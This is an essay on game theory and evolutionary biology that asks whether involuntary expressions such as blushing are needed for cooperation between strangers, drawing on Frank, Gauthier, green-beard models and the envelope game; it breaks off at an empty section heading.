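# Whether involuntary expression of mental states is needed for cooperation between agents

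## Cooperation when the other's intentions are hidden

An involuntary expression is an observable change, such as a blush, a sob or a trembling hand, that a mental state causes and that the agent cannot readily produce or suppress at will. Economists, biologists and philosophers have asked whether such expressions help explain why people cooperate with strangers. The economist Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that they do, using the blush as an example. A blush can expose a lie, which harms the liar at that moment, but a reputation for blushing may be an advantage when a deal depends on trust.

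The idea is older than Frank, and it has hostile critics. In *Why do people cooperate?*, the game theorist Binmore (2006) traces it back through the philosopher David Gauthier to Charles Darwin, who considered it at length and rejected it. Binmore says game theorists call it the Transparent Disposition Fallacy, and he objects that any newspaper is full of successful deceit. That is true, but it shows only that faces sometimes mislead, and a fallible sign can still be worth reading. How much anyone should expect from such signs depends on the problem they are supposed to solve.

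### A single exchange between strangers

In a minimal example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, and each prefers the other's colour. Suppose each values their own cap at 2 and the other's at 4. They are strangers who will meet only once, and nobody will make either of them keep a promise. Each decides whether to hand over the cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect) without seeing what the other does. The first number in each cell is Bill's payoff.

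| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bill cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Bill defects | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If Rose hands over her cap, Bill gets 4 by handing over his and 6 by keeping it. If Rose keeps hers, Bill gets 0 by handing over his and 2 by keeping it. Keeping is better by 2 either way, so defection dominates, and the same holds for Rose. Both keep their caps and get 2 each, when a swap would have given them 4 each. Each player only has to know his or her own payoffs for the argument to work. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, neither has to know anything about the other's values or rationality.

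Information about the partner therefore does not, by itself, lead to cooperation. Let *p* be the probability that Rose cooperates. Bill expects 4*p* from cooperating and 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 2 from defecting, so defecting gains him 2 more whatever *p* is, including *p* = 1. Even if Rose's face revealed her choice perfectly, a purely selfish Bill would still keep his cap.

So readability needs to be combined with something else to produce cooperation. One possibility is that some agents are conditional cooperators, who cooperate with partners they take to be cooperators even though they would gain more by exploiting them. Another is that players are free to walk away. Suppose either player can decline the deal and take a payoff between 2 and 4. Defection then no longer dominates, because the best response to a defector is to decline. Now even a selfish Bill wants to know what Rose will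 do, and if Rose looks like a defector, she may find nobody to deal with.

Taking turns does not solve the problem. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer whose corn ripens second would have to help first. He expects nothing in return, because once his neighbour's harvest is in, the neighbour will have no reason to repay him. So neither helps, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security."

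### Why promises alone do not help

Bill and Rose could talk first. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that bind nobody and, in the formal definition in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), have no effect on payoffs. Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and receivers ignore them. In some games this is the only kind of equilibrium, for example when the sender wants the same response from the receiver whatever the truth is.

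Bill is such a sender. Rose's cooperation raises his payoff from 0 to 4 if he plans to hand over his cap, and from 2 to 6 if he plans to keep it. He gains 4 either way, so he will promise his cap whatever he plans to do, and Rose learns nothing from the promise. Even if Bill were incapable of lying and Rose believed him, she would still have an incentive to keep her cap, because she would get 6 by keeping it and 4 by giving it up.

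Neither obstacle applies to all talk. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that economists sometimes wrongly assume that communication leads to efficient outcomes and at other times wrongly assume that nobody should believe it. Talk can inform when interests partly align. Suppose two hunters each get 4 from a stag they catch together, 3 from a hare caught alone, and 0 from waiting for a partner who never comes. A hunter who has decided on hare gets 3 whatever the other does, so he has nothing to gain by announcing "stag". A hunter who believes the announcement does best by joining in. The prisoner's dilemma is the hard case because it has neither of these features.

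*Only the illusion of possible collusion?* reports a laboratory experiment on competing firms in which participants faced prisoner's dilemma payoffs and could send cheap-talk signals. Only those who thought they shared a goal with their competitor correctly updated their beliefs about the competitor's next move.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) treats understanding other agents, communicating with them and making credible commitments as separate capacities. In the paper's example, a driver wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver may be willing to make room, but only if the first commits to moving on and not staying in the gap. Bill and Rose understand the game and can talk as much as they like, but they can't make credible commitments. Involuntary expression is attractive as a theory because it would supply both understanding and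 some commitment. Rose would see what Bill intends, and Bill could not show her a different intention.

People cooperate in this game far more than the dominance argument predicts. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, had participants play once, in one of four games that differed only in the payoff from mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as that payoff rose. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, had students play the game without advance warning after a ten-minute conversation. The game paid $6 each for mutual cooperation, $3 each for mutual defection, $9 to a lone defector and nothing to a lone cooperator. These payoffs are one and a half times those in the cap game. The students cooperated in 136 of 206 decisions, or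 66%.

Binmore accepts numbers like these for first-time players and thinks they reflect habits from everyday life, where people meet again. He notes that about 90% of subjects end up contributing nothing when they play similar public-goods games repeatedly against new opponents. In his view, there is no special mechanism behind the first-round generosity. The expression hypothesis is a rival explanation of it.

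### Signals, cues and coercive displays

Saying that a blush "communicates" something blurs a distinction that the hypothesis depends on. McCullough and Reed (2016), in *What the face communicates*, separate signals, cues and coercive displays. A signal is a trait or act that evolved, or that somebody designed, because of its effect on receivers, who respond to it because responding has generally benefited them too. For example, when a jay calls at a stalking predator, the predator gives up a hunt it would probably have lost, and the jay gets back to feeding. A cue informs receivers but did not evolve for that purpose. The rustle of a bird foraging in dry leaves guides predators to it, and the bird would be better off without the noise. A coercive display evolved because of its effect on receivers, but it exploits a response that they have for other reasons and that may harm them. A sudden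 lunge that makes a rival flinch and drop its food exploits a startle reflex, which animals have because flinching at sudden movement is usually beneficial.

If blushing or crying evolved because it lets strangers trust each other, it is a signal. Showing this requires evidence that people benefited from having their own expressions read. Evidence that observers can read a person's intentions from the face is not enough, because a cue, which informs observers but did not evolve to do so, can be just as readable. If being read did not benefit the person making the expression, natural selection should have been reducing it.

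Biologists call a signal "honest" if it correlates with the state it indicates well enough for receivers to gain by responding. An honest signal can still be wrong fairly often, and honesty in this sense, unlike moral honesty, doesn't require anyone to intend anything.

### Three senses of "involuntary"

"Involuntary" can mean that an agent cannot produce an expression at will, that the agent cannot suppress it at will, or that it is causally tied to the underlying state. Ordinary expressions can have some of these properties without the others.

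| | Hard to produce at will? | Hard to suppress at will? | Causal tie to a state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blush | Yes | Yes | Yes, to embarrassment |
| Posed smile | No | No | None to pleasure |
| Poker player's tremor | No | Yes | Yes, to arousal |
| Dashboard warning light | The car has no will, but its maker could have wired it differently | As for production | Yes, while the sensor works |

The blush passes every test and can still mislead. Its cause is embarrassment, and an honest person who notices that others suspect her may be thoroughly embarrassed. A causal tie is only as useful as the state at the other end of it. (The word "readily" in the definition also matters for the blush, since an actor might bring one on by dwelling on some old humiliation.)

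A nervous player cannot keep his hand from shaking, but a calm one can shake his on purpose, so a steady hand is decent evidence of calm, while a shaking hand might be an act. By contrast, if people can hide an expression but cannot fake it, Rose can learn something from its presence but little from its absence. To recognize goodwill, she needs a sign that Bill cannot produce if he is ill-disposed, and to recognize ill will, she needs one that he cannot hide.

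Someone else may have chosen the causal link between a state and its signal, as with a car's oil warning light. The car cannot keep the light off when the oil runs low, but the manufacturer decided to include the light and chose what triggers it and at what threshold. A driver who trusts the light is therefore trusting the manufacturer, even though the car cannot lie.

Koliofotis, in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, argues that social emotions cause both cooperative behaviour and its visible marker, so evolution cannot suppress the behaviour without also changing the marker. Researchers disagree about whether human facial expressions are tied that closely to emotions. Basic emotion theory, as described in a critical article in Emotion Researcher, *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later*, posits an automatic link between each basic emotion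 and a facial expression. On this theory, cultural rules mask the link imperfectly, so traces of the real feeling leak out. Küster, in *Hidden tears and scrambled joy*, interprets the evidence as showing that what people feel and what they display are only loosely linked. He doubts that leakage could have survived in competitive settings, where it would have given so much away. If Küster is right, fewer expressions are involuntary than everyday intuition suggests, though he makes a partial exception for infant crying and emotional tears.

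### Deception and hedging

In the biological sense, neither deception nor honesty requires intention. Deception occurs when a sender's trait or act leads a receiver to respond as if something were true when it isn't, and the sender benefits. For example, fiddler crabs that lose a claw sometimes regrow a weaker one that still frightens off rivals with smaller but stronger claws. In the cap game, if Bill promises Rose his cap but doesn't hand it over, and Rose acts on the promise, he goes from 2 to 6 and she goes from 2 to 0.

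Hedging is giving up part of a possible gain to keep options open, and both sides do it. A receiver hedges by checking a partner before dealing, or by limiting what a bad partner can take. Suppose Bill has a sack of grain and Rose has a sack of beans, each worth 2 to its owner and 4 to the other person. If each hands over half, each ends up with 3, made up of 1 from the half they kept and 2 from the half they received. If Bill hands over half and Rose gives nothing, he still has 1. Compared with handing over the whole sack, Bill has given up 1 of a possible 4 and cut his possible loss from 2 to 1.

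A sender hedges by staying ambiguous or uncommitted. Küster argues that being too easy to read has real disadvantages. Visible fear can attract a predator or show a rival that the sender is ready to give up a resource without a fight, so senders should be good at producing ambiguity, noise and plausible deniability. Hedging differs from deception because the receiver need not end up believing anything false and may simply remain uncertain. But the sender loses partners, because somebody who wanted a clear sign of goodwill will go elsewhere.

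Most authors use other terms for this kind of hedging. Frank calls the receiver's side "scrutiny". *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports his argument that evolutionary investment in scrutiny should grow with the loss from encountering cheats, and also predicts that investment in manipulation should grow with the gain from successful cheating. Other game theorists use "looking" to mean that a player checks how large the temptation is before deciding whether to cooperate. On the sender's side, researchers study "covert signalling", in which likely allies catch the message and everyone else misses it.

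### Four versions of the claim

People who say that cooperation needs involuntary expression may mean quite different things, and evidence that sinks one version can leave another untouched.

1. The universal version: all cooperation needs it. One clear case of stable cooperation without it is enough to refute this, and repeated dealings and reputation are obvious places to look.

2. The one-shot version: cooperation between strangers who will not meet again needs it. This is closest to what Frank and the economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed. Manson and colleagues set out two rival explanations: selection among cultural groups, and an ancestral world in which one meeting usually predicted more. "Needs" is also ambiguous here. It might mean that two strangers cannot cooperate today unless they can read each other, and people who cooperate with unseen partners in anonymous experiments count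 heavily against that. Or it might mean that the disposition to cooperate with strangers could not have evolved without readable faces. Anonymous experiments say much less about that, because a disposition that evolved face to face could persist when the face is missing.

3. The cost version: cooperation can do without it, but the substitutes cost more. Contracts, background checks and cautious half-trades all use up some of the gain from cooperating. Testing this means comparing costs, including what senders lose by being readable when they would rather not be.

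4. The modest version: it helps, at least sometimes. This requires only that cooperation is more frequent or more profitable in some settings when expressions are visible than when they are not. It is the easiest version to satisfy and the least interesting, since a blush that rescued one deal in a hundred would be enough.

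## Why a visible disposition can make cooperation pay between strangers

Knowing what Rose will do does not change a selfish Bill's best move, so Frank starts with a population in which some people are not selfish. In his 1987 article and his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, "cooperators" keep their side of a bargain even when nobody could punish them for breaking it, while "defectors" always break it in that situation. People pair up for a single venture, and whichever type earns more becomes more common. The payoffs in the book match those in the cap game.

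### A population of cooperators and defectors

Let *h* be the share of cooperators. If defectors look and behave exactly like cooperators until they cheat, people can only pair up at random. A cooperator then earns 4 with probability *h* and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4*h*. A defector averages 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 2 + 4*h*. Defectors therefore average 2 more than cooperators whatever the value of *h*, so the cooperators die out.

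Now every cooperator has a mark that anyone can see without effort and no defector can copy. Frank imagines a red C on the forehead. Cooperators deal only with one another and earn 4. Defectors can deal only with each other and earn 2, so this time the defectors die out.

Neither outcome closely resembles human society, where, as Frank notes in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, honest people and cheats live side by side. He gets a mixture by making the mark take effort to read. A cooperator can give up 1 unit of payoff, in time, attention or enquiries, to find out who the other cooperators are. She then pairs off with one of them and nets 4 − 1 = 3. Or she can skip the check, trust whoever turns up, and earn 4*h* on average. The two policies are equally good when 4*h* = 3, or *h* = 0.75.

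The population tends to return to that point from either side. If 90% of people are cooperators, blind trust earns them 3.6, so nobody checks for the mark. Defectors then go undetected, earn 2 + 3.6 = 5.6, and multiply. If only 60% are cooperators, blind trust earns them 2.4, so they check and net 3 instead. Defectors can then deal only with each other, so they earn 2 and become less common.

When the share of cooperators is exactly 0.75, cooperators earn 3 whether they check or trust. Defectors would earn 5 if no cooperator checked and 2 if all of them did, so the population can stay at 0.75 only if just enough cooperators check to leave defectors earning 3 as well. That requires a quarter of a defector's deals to be with unsuspecting cooperators, since 6 × ¼ + 2 × ¾ = 3. Everyone then earns 1 less than in a society without defectors, so cooperators lose the cost of a check whether or not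 they check. If a check costs *k*, the resting point is 1 − *k*/4, so a lower cost leaves a smaller share of defectors. If *k* is above 2, cooperators who check earn less than defectors earn from one another, and cooperation collapses.

The result depends heavily on the flat fee, a single payment of 1 that covers the whole search for a partner, however long it takes. If a cooperator instead pays 1 for each stranger she inspects, she will inspect 1/*h* people on average before she finds another cooperator, and she nets 4 − 1/*h*. That is never more than 4*h*, so checking never beats blind trust and nothing stops defectors from spreading. At half a unit per inspection, checking beats blind trust again over a wide range, and the population can settle at about 85% cooperators. But it has to start with more than 25%. Below that, searching uses up so much of the gain that cooperators who check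 earn less than 2, and a rare honest mutant cannot spread. Frank's mechanism is therefore better at explaining how a mixed population persists than how it began.

Real expressions are also less clear-cut than a letter on the forehead. In the 1987 article, cooperators show more of some observable feature than defectors on average, but the two groups overlap. Whether an expression justifies cooperating therefore depends partly on how common cooperators are. Suppose a cooperator can get 2 by declining a partner. She should accept him if he is more likely than not to be a cooperator, because a 50% chance of 4 is worth 2. Now suppose he gives her a kind of smile that is three times as common among cooperators as among defectors. If half the population are cooperators, the smile raises her estimate from 50% to 75%, and she should accept. If a fifth are, it raises her estimate from 20% to about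 43%, and she should decline.

### How readable people have to be

Gauthier had quantified this problem in *Morals by Agreement*, although he was asking about rational choice, not evolution. He compared two dispositions. A "straightforward maximizer" chooses whatever option gives her the most utility at the time. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with people she takes to be similarly constrained and defects against everyone else. MacIntosh sets out the argument in two steps in *Two Gauthiers?*. First, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it brings the highest utility one can in practice get from dealings with people who share it. Second, once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

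If everyone could see everyone else's disposition perfectly, the first step would be easy. Gauthier supposed that people are only "translucent", meaning that others detect their disposition better than chance but not with certainty. The question is how much better than chance detection must be for cooperation to pay.

Scale the payoffs so that exploiting a partner gives 1, mutual cooperation *u″*, mutual non-cooperation *u′*, and falling victim to an exploiter 0. Three probabilities matter:

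- *r* is the chance that a randomly chosen partner is a constrained maximizer.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one mistakes him for her own kind, and he exploits her.

Both types get *u′* when nothing special happens. A constrained maximizer gains *u″* − *u′* when she meets her own kind and they recognise each other, and loses *u′* when a straightforward maximizer fools her. Her expected payoff is

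*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*.

A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − *u′* when he finds a victim, so he expects

*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*).

Setting the former above the latter and dividing through by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives Gauthier's condition. Constrained maximizers do better when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)].

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second term measures the danger from exploiters, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

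Dividing the cap-game payoffs by 6 gives *u″* = 2/3 and *u′* = 1/3. If half the population are constrained maximizers, the first term is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 and the second is (1/6)/(1/6) = 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. At exactly three times, such as *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.2, both types expect 0.4, or 2.4 in the original units. For any *r*, the threshold in this game is 1 + 1/*r*.

To express that ratio as an accuracy, suppose that each constrained maximizer judges a partner's type correctly with probability *a*, whichever type it is, and that errors are independent. Two constrained maximizers can then half-recognise each other, as when Rose trusts Bill and hands over her cap but Bill misjudges Rose and keeps his. Gauthier's original condition leaves out this accidental exploitation, and *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) corrects his argument to include it.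 In the cap game, the correction slightly lowers the accuracy that constrained maximizers need, because Bill's accidental gain of 4 is larger than Rose's loss of 2. When *r* is one half, the required accuracy falls from about 79% to 75%. The right-hand column below includes the correction.

| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed | Accuracy must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | 2 | 67% |
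| 1 in 2 | 3 | 75% |
| 1 in 4 | 5 | 83% |
| 1 in 10 | 11 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 101 | 99% |

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so showing that people read strangers better than chance is far from enough to support the argument. These figures are for the cap game's payoffs, and a larger gain from mutual cooperation would lower all of them. A later section covers how well people read strangers in practice.

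Frank's and Gauthier's proposals share a core idea, but their populations behave differently. Frank's returns to 75% cooperators after a disturbance. In Gauthier's, with *p*/*q* fixed at 3, an even split between constrained and straightforward maximizers is an unstable equilibrium. If slightly more than half are constrained, their disposition does better and everyone should adopt it, whereas if slightly fewer are, everyone should drop it. The populations differ because Frank's cooperators become less vigilant as defectors become rare, which lets defectors exploit them, while Gauthier's agents read each other's dispositions with the same accuracy whatever the mix.

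The knife-edge is awkward for Gauthier's larger aim of deriving moral constraint from rationality alone. Franssen argues that the case for constrained maximization may hold only for a single agent who joins a population of simple rule-followers and can therefore take *r* as given. But if everyone chooses a disposition at once, *r* depends on their choices, and a rational agent who expects the others to be straightforward should be straightforward too.

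MacIntosh's argument also has a gap between its two steps. Once Rose has handed over her cap, Bill would get 6 by keeping his and 4 by giving it up, and it isn't obvious why the usefulness of his disposition makes it rational to take the 4. Philosophers have argued about this at length, but the evolutionary question doesn't depend on the answer, because an honest man with a readable face can prosper whether or not his honesty is rational.

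### When it is enough to feel readable

Frank's and Gauthier's arguments both require that people can actually read one another. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) requires only that players believe they might be read. A player who intends to cooperate believes that if he changes his mind, there is a probability α that his partner will notice, perhaps by sensing his guilt, and defect in response. He also believes that a partner who notices nothing will cooperate with probability β.

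Say that he loses *c* by cooperating and his partner gains *b*. If he cooperates, he expects β*b* − *c*. If he defects, he keeps *c*, but his partner's chance of cooperating falls from β to (1 − α)β, so he expects (1 − α)β*b*. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting exactly when αβ*b* ≥ *c*, as the proof in the full version of Capraro and Halpern's *Translucent Players* (2018) shows. In the cap game, the owner loses 2 by handing over a cap and the other person gains 4, so αβ must be at least one half.

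This player is entirely selfish. Reading Rose's face would not help him, as the dominance argument showed, but he cares whether Rose can read his. The condition depends only on his beliefs, not on whether Rose would in fact notice anything, so Capraro and Halpern can apply the model to anonymous games that people play over computers, where they cannot see each other's faces. They suggest that people carry the belief over from everyday life, where they do give away their plans. In support, they cite work by Gilovich and colleagues, who found that liars overestimate how easily others detect their lies. They also mention experiments in which pictures of watching eyes led people to give more in public-goods games and to litter less.

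The beliefs would have to be strong, though. A selfish student in Manson and colleagues' experiment who correctly predicted the 66% cooperation rate would have cooperated only if he thought his partner had at least a 76% chance of noticing if he decided to defect instead. Some people may believe this after ten minutes of conversation, but it is less plausible for someone alone at a terminal.

The model does better at explaining how cooperation varies from game to game. In a public-goods game, each of *N* players decides how much of a dollar to put into a pool, and every dollar in the pool pays each player ρ, which is less than a dollar. By the same reasoning as before, a translucent player contributes everything if αβρ(*N* − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ. If ρ is 50 cents, αβ must be at least 0.5 in a group of three but only 0.1 in a group of eleven, because a larger group has more people who might notice a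 defection and stop giving. Experimenters find more giving in larger groups and with higher returns. When firms compete on price, adding firms makes cooperation rarer. The model predicts this too, because a single rival can make a high price unprofitable by undercutting it. Capraro and Halpern argue that most rival theories fail to predict at least one of the patterns they list.

If they are right, some people cooperate with unseen strangers because they mistakenly feel visible, so cooperation in anonymous experiments is weaker evidence against the expression hypothesis than it seems. But a mistaken belief that costs people money should fade with practice. Binmore describes a decline in giving among experienced players, which fits this prediction, but giving would also decline if players learned to expect less from each other, which lowers β.

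### The green-beard objection

Frank and Gauthier both assume that anyone who shows the sign has the disposition. Biologists know this assumption from a thought experiment by W. D. Hamilton, who in 1964 imagined a gene that gives its bearers a conspicuous feature, makes them recognise that feature in others, and makes them help anyone who has it. Richard Dawkins later made the feature a green beard, which gave the thought experiment its name.

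Such a gene can spread. *Greenbeards* (Gardner and West, 2010) analyzes the case where a bearer helps only fellow bearers, losing fitness *c* and giving the other fitness *b*. If a share *p* of the population carries the gene, its net advantage is *p*(*b* − *c*). This is positive whenever *b* is larger than *c*, even if the gene is rare and its bearers have no other genes in common. Green beards also exist in nature. In the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, cells with a gene called *csa* stick to one another and build a fruiting body together, leaving out cells without the gene.

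A "falsebeard", a mutant that keeps the beard but stops helping, can undermine this kind of cooperation. Gardner and West take a population in which everyone has the green-beard gene and introduce another gene that switches off the helping but not the beard. Selection favours this second gene whether it is rare or common. In the cap game, the reason is that falsebeards always earn 2 more than genuine cooperators. The first falsebeard earns 6 among marked cooperators who earn 4 each. When a share *h* of the population is still genuine, genuine cooperators earn 4*h* and falsebeards earn 2 + 4*h*. These are the same payoffs as in the world of perfect mimicry, where the cooperators died out.

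Gardner and West name Frank's 1987 model among several that rely on a green beard without acknowledging it. This criticism of the model seems correct. The model contains only cooperators with a mark and defectors without it, so it leaves out defectors who have the cooperators' mark. Scrutiny would not expose these defectors, because it only gives a better look at the mark.

Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, present an experimental challenge as well. People playing the prisoner's dilemma predicted others' choices better than chance, yet selfish players earned more than conditional cooperators. The paper concludes that evolution would favour the selfish. Gauthier's condition demands so much accuracy that the cooperators' lower earnings are unsurprising. Laboratory income is also a narrow measure of success, because it leaves out whatever a trustworthy person gains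 when others seek her out as a partner. But Frank's argument depends on that gain being real, and the experiment provides no evidence for it.

Frank (2005), in a reply also called *Altruists with Green Beards*, accepts that his proposal is related to the green-beard hypothesis, but argues that an emotional display is too complicated for defectors to acquire. Selection would not favour the first steps towards a counterfeit, because they would lower fitness and bring no immediate benefit. This argument works against a cheat that has to build the display from nothing, as one species of butterfly must when it evolves to resemble another. However, a falsebeard can descend from cooperators, in which case it inherits the whole working display and only has to lose the disposition.

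Frank has also suggested that cooperators could stay ahead of falsebeards by changing the mark. This is difficult because a new mark does not help its first bearer unless someone else recognises it and responds to it. At least two unrelated people would therefore need the same mutation at about the same time, whereas a lone falsebeard benefits immediately.

Gardner and West expect green beards to occur mostly in microbes, where the path from gene to trait is short and the beard is hard to separate from the behaviour. Yet some mutant cells of the same amoeba apparently still display and recognise the marker while avoiding the stalk of the fruiting body, where cells die for the benefit of the rest, and so leave more spores. A beard and a behaviour can also stay linked without sharing a single gene. In side-blotched lizards, males with blue throats team up to guard mates, and although separate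 genes control the throat colour and the teamwork, strong selection connected with the mating system keeps them together. Human smiles and honesty each depend on many genes and on upbringing, and nobody has identified a comparable force that would keep them together.

### One emotion behind both the face and the act

Koliofotis's red-beard explanation, with its single emotional cause, would supply the missing bond:

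cooperative behaviour ← emotion → visible marker

Suppose a mutation weakens a man's capacity for sympathy. He becomes less inclined to cooperate, but his face also becomes less warm, because sympathy was what warmed it. He has lost the beard along with the disposition, so he is not a falsebeard. Nor does he gain from the change. Cooperators now pass him over, and he earns 2 from other defectors where he used to earn 4. On this view genuine expressions stay honest because of how people are built, and they need not be costly to produce. (The conditions under which costs keep signals honest come up in the next sections.)

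This answers one form of the objection. If the only way to stop cooperating were to stop feeling, the marked defector could not easily arise, and Frank could reasonably leave him out.

The diagram has two arrows, and a mutation can act on either. Between feeling sympathy for Rose and handing her the cap, Bill has to notice the temptation to keep it, weigh it and resist it. A gene that made him slightly worse at resisting would leave his sympathy and his warm expression intact, but he would keep the cap. The red-beard explanation excludes this case because it depends on the assumption that any mutation affecting the behaviour does so through the emotion, which is the point in dispute. People are sometimes moved by a charity appeal and give nothing, so the feeling does not always lead to the act.

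Its defenders reply that natural selection usually modifies existing mechanisms, so the marker and the behaviour probably share parts, and changing one will often disturb the other. That is plausible, but it would only make separating them slow or clumsy, and selection has had a long time and would favour each small step.

The argument is easier to defend if it claims that falsebeards lose out in their other dealings, rather than that they are nearly impossible. Frank suggested that the emotions behind honesty first evolved to control impulses, by helping people pass up a small gain now for a larger one later. If the same link between feeling and acting also keeps friendships and long partnerships going, a man in whom it is broken will cheat his friends too. Suppose that a share *s* of his dealings are with strangers he will never see again, and that being a falsebeard gains him 2 in each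 of those but loses him *L* in each of the others. Honesty survives if *L*(1 − *s*) is larger than 2*s*. If one dealing in ten is with such a stranger, *L* must exceed about 0.22, and if half of them are, it must exceed 2.

Under those conditions a readable face could stay trustworthy for a very long time, because cheating damages lasting relationships. This brings Frank's account close to its rival, the explanation from an ancestral world of repeated meetings. The face would still let honest strangers find each other and earn 4 instead of 2, but only while most dealings were not with strangers.

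## The cost of hedging when a partner cannot be read

An expression that nobody could fake would make some hedging unnecessary, so its value depends on how much the hedging costs.

### What a readable face saves the receiver

A cooperator in the cap game who cannot tell cooperators from defectors has three options. She can trust whoever turns up, which earns her 4*h* on average when a share *h* of people are cooperators. She can give up 1 to find a cooperator, which leaves her with 3. Or she can stay out and keep her own cap, worth 2. If cooperators' faces reliably identified them, she would earn 4 without giving up anything to find one. The expression is therefore worth 4 minus the highest of the three other payoffs.

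| Share of cooperators (*h*) | Trust anyone | Check | Stay out | Value of the expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |

A readable expression is never worth more than the check it replaces, and it is worth less when nearly everyone is honest, because blind trust then rarely goes wrong. If checking were impossible, the expression's value when half the population cooperates (*h* = 0.5) would double to 2. Expression should therefore be most useful where defectors are common and other ways of vetting people are costly or missing. The population in Frank's scrutiny model settles at *h* = 0.75, the highest share of cooperators at which a readable face still saves the full cost of checking.

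These figures assume that she can keep looking at strangers until she finds a cooperator. If she meets only one stranger and can read his face, she gets 4 by accepting a cooperator or 2 by declining a defector, so she averages 2 + 2*h*. The value of the expression is then 1 at *h* = 0.5, 0.5 at *h* = 0.75 and 0.2 at *h* = 0.9. It is also 0.2 at *h* = 0.1, because she would decline almost everyone anyway.

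All of these savings go to the receiver, but natural selection favours an expression only if the sender benefits. She could benefit, for example, if partners approach her first because they don't have to spend effort vetting her. If partners are scarce, though, she may gain little from sparing them that effort.

### Helping without checking the cost

People tend to be suspicious of a colleague who asks how long a paper is before agreeing to proofread it. The question keeps open the option of refusing. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) model this kind of hedging with what they call the envelope game.

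A helper and a partner meet repeatedly. At the start of each round, the helper receives an envelope with the amount she would earn by defecting written inside. This temptation is a low amount *L* with probability *p*, which is more than half, and otherwise a high amount *H*. She chooses whether to open the envelope, and then whether to cooperate or defect. The partner sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship. If he continues it, there is another round with probability *w*. Cooperating earns the helper *a*, which is less than *L*. The partner gains when she cooperates, but loses so much when she defects that he would rather have no helper than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

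An unbroken relationship lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average, so it is worth *a*/(1 − *w*) to the helper. Suppose the partner leaves if she either looks or defects. If she looks, she has lost him, so she might as well defect whatever the envelope contains. That earns her *pL* + (1 − *p*)*H* on average. Cooperating without looking is therefore an equilibrium when

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pL* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

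If the partner doesn't mind the helper looking and leaves only after a defection, the helper will sooner or later find *H* in the envelope. She will then cooperate only if the relationship is worth at least that much to her, so the condition becomes *a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *H*. She has to withstand the largest temptation rather than the average one she would face if she didn't look.

For example, let *a* = 1, *w* = 0.8, *L* = 2, *H* = 10 and *p* = ¾. The relationship is worth 5 to the helper and the average temptation is 4, so she does best by never looking. If she could look without losing her partner, she would cooperate when she saw 2 and defect when she saw 10, and she would earn about 8.1 over the relationship. Suppose the partner gains 1 each time she cooperates and loses 4 when she defects. He would gain 5 from a helper who never looks and lose about 0.6 from one who looks. If he sees her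 look, he can infer that she will defect when the temptation is large enough, although the looking itself does not hurt him.

This is why partners prefer helpers who don't look, although not in every relationship. If *H* were 4.5, even a helper who looked would stay loyal, so the partner would have no reason to care whether the helper looked. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a business partner who could cut you out of a deal but would lose more by ending the partnership. They also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Cooperation without looking emerged from many of the thousands of random starting mixtures. But a population in which helpers always defect and partners always leave is stable whatever the payoffs.

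The theory works only if partners can notice when someone looks at the cost of helping. Hoffman and colleagues point out that people who deliberate react more slowly, their pupils widen and their hearts beat faster, and sometimes they blush or stammer. Frank's account requires involuntary expression to show lasting loyalty, and his critics object that people could evolve to be in love today and leave tomorrow. The envelope game requires only that nobody can look while appearing not to. Hoffman and colleagues consider this more realistic, and it is for the proofreader, because she has to ask somebody for the page count. But a helper who could find out the cost privately and then agree at once would earn the 8.1, so selection would favour secret looking much as it favours the falsebeard. Hoffman and colleagues say that researchers have not yet ruled out that people can learn to display love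 while still attending to its costs.

The evidence is suggestive. In one cited experiment, people who read about someone returning a lost wallet judged him more favourably if he had not hesitated. This fits the model, but readers might also have taken hesitation as a sign that he wanted to keep the money, which would count against him even if he had never calculated anything.

In a variant of the game that bears on cooperation between strangers, a helper who looks also learns how likely the relationship is to continue. A helper who doesn't look will cooperate even in an encounter that turns out to be the last. Generosity to a stranger could then be a by-product of a habit that benefits the helper in longer relationships. Hoffman and colleagues cite a supporting experiment, in which subjects cooperated more with people who, when they helped a third party, had believed that nobody would have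 a chance to return the favor.

### Staying ambiguous to keep partners

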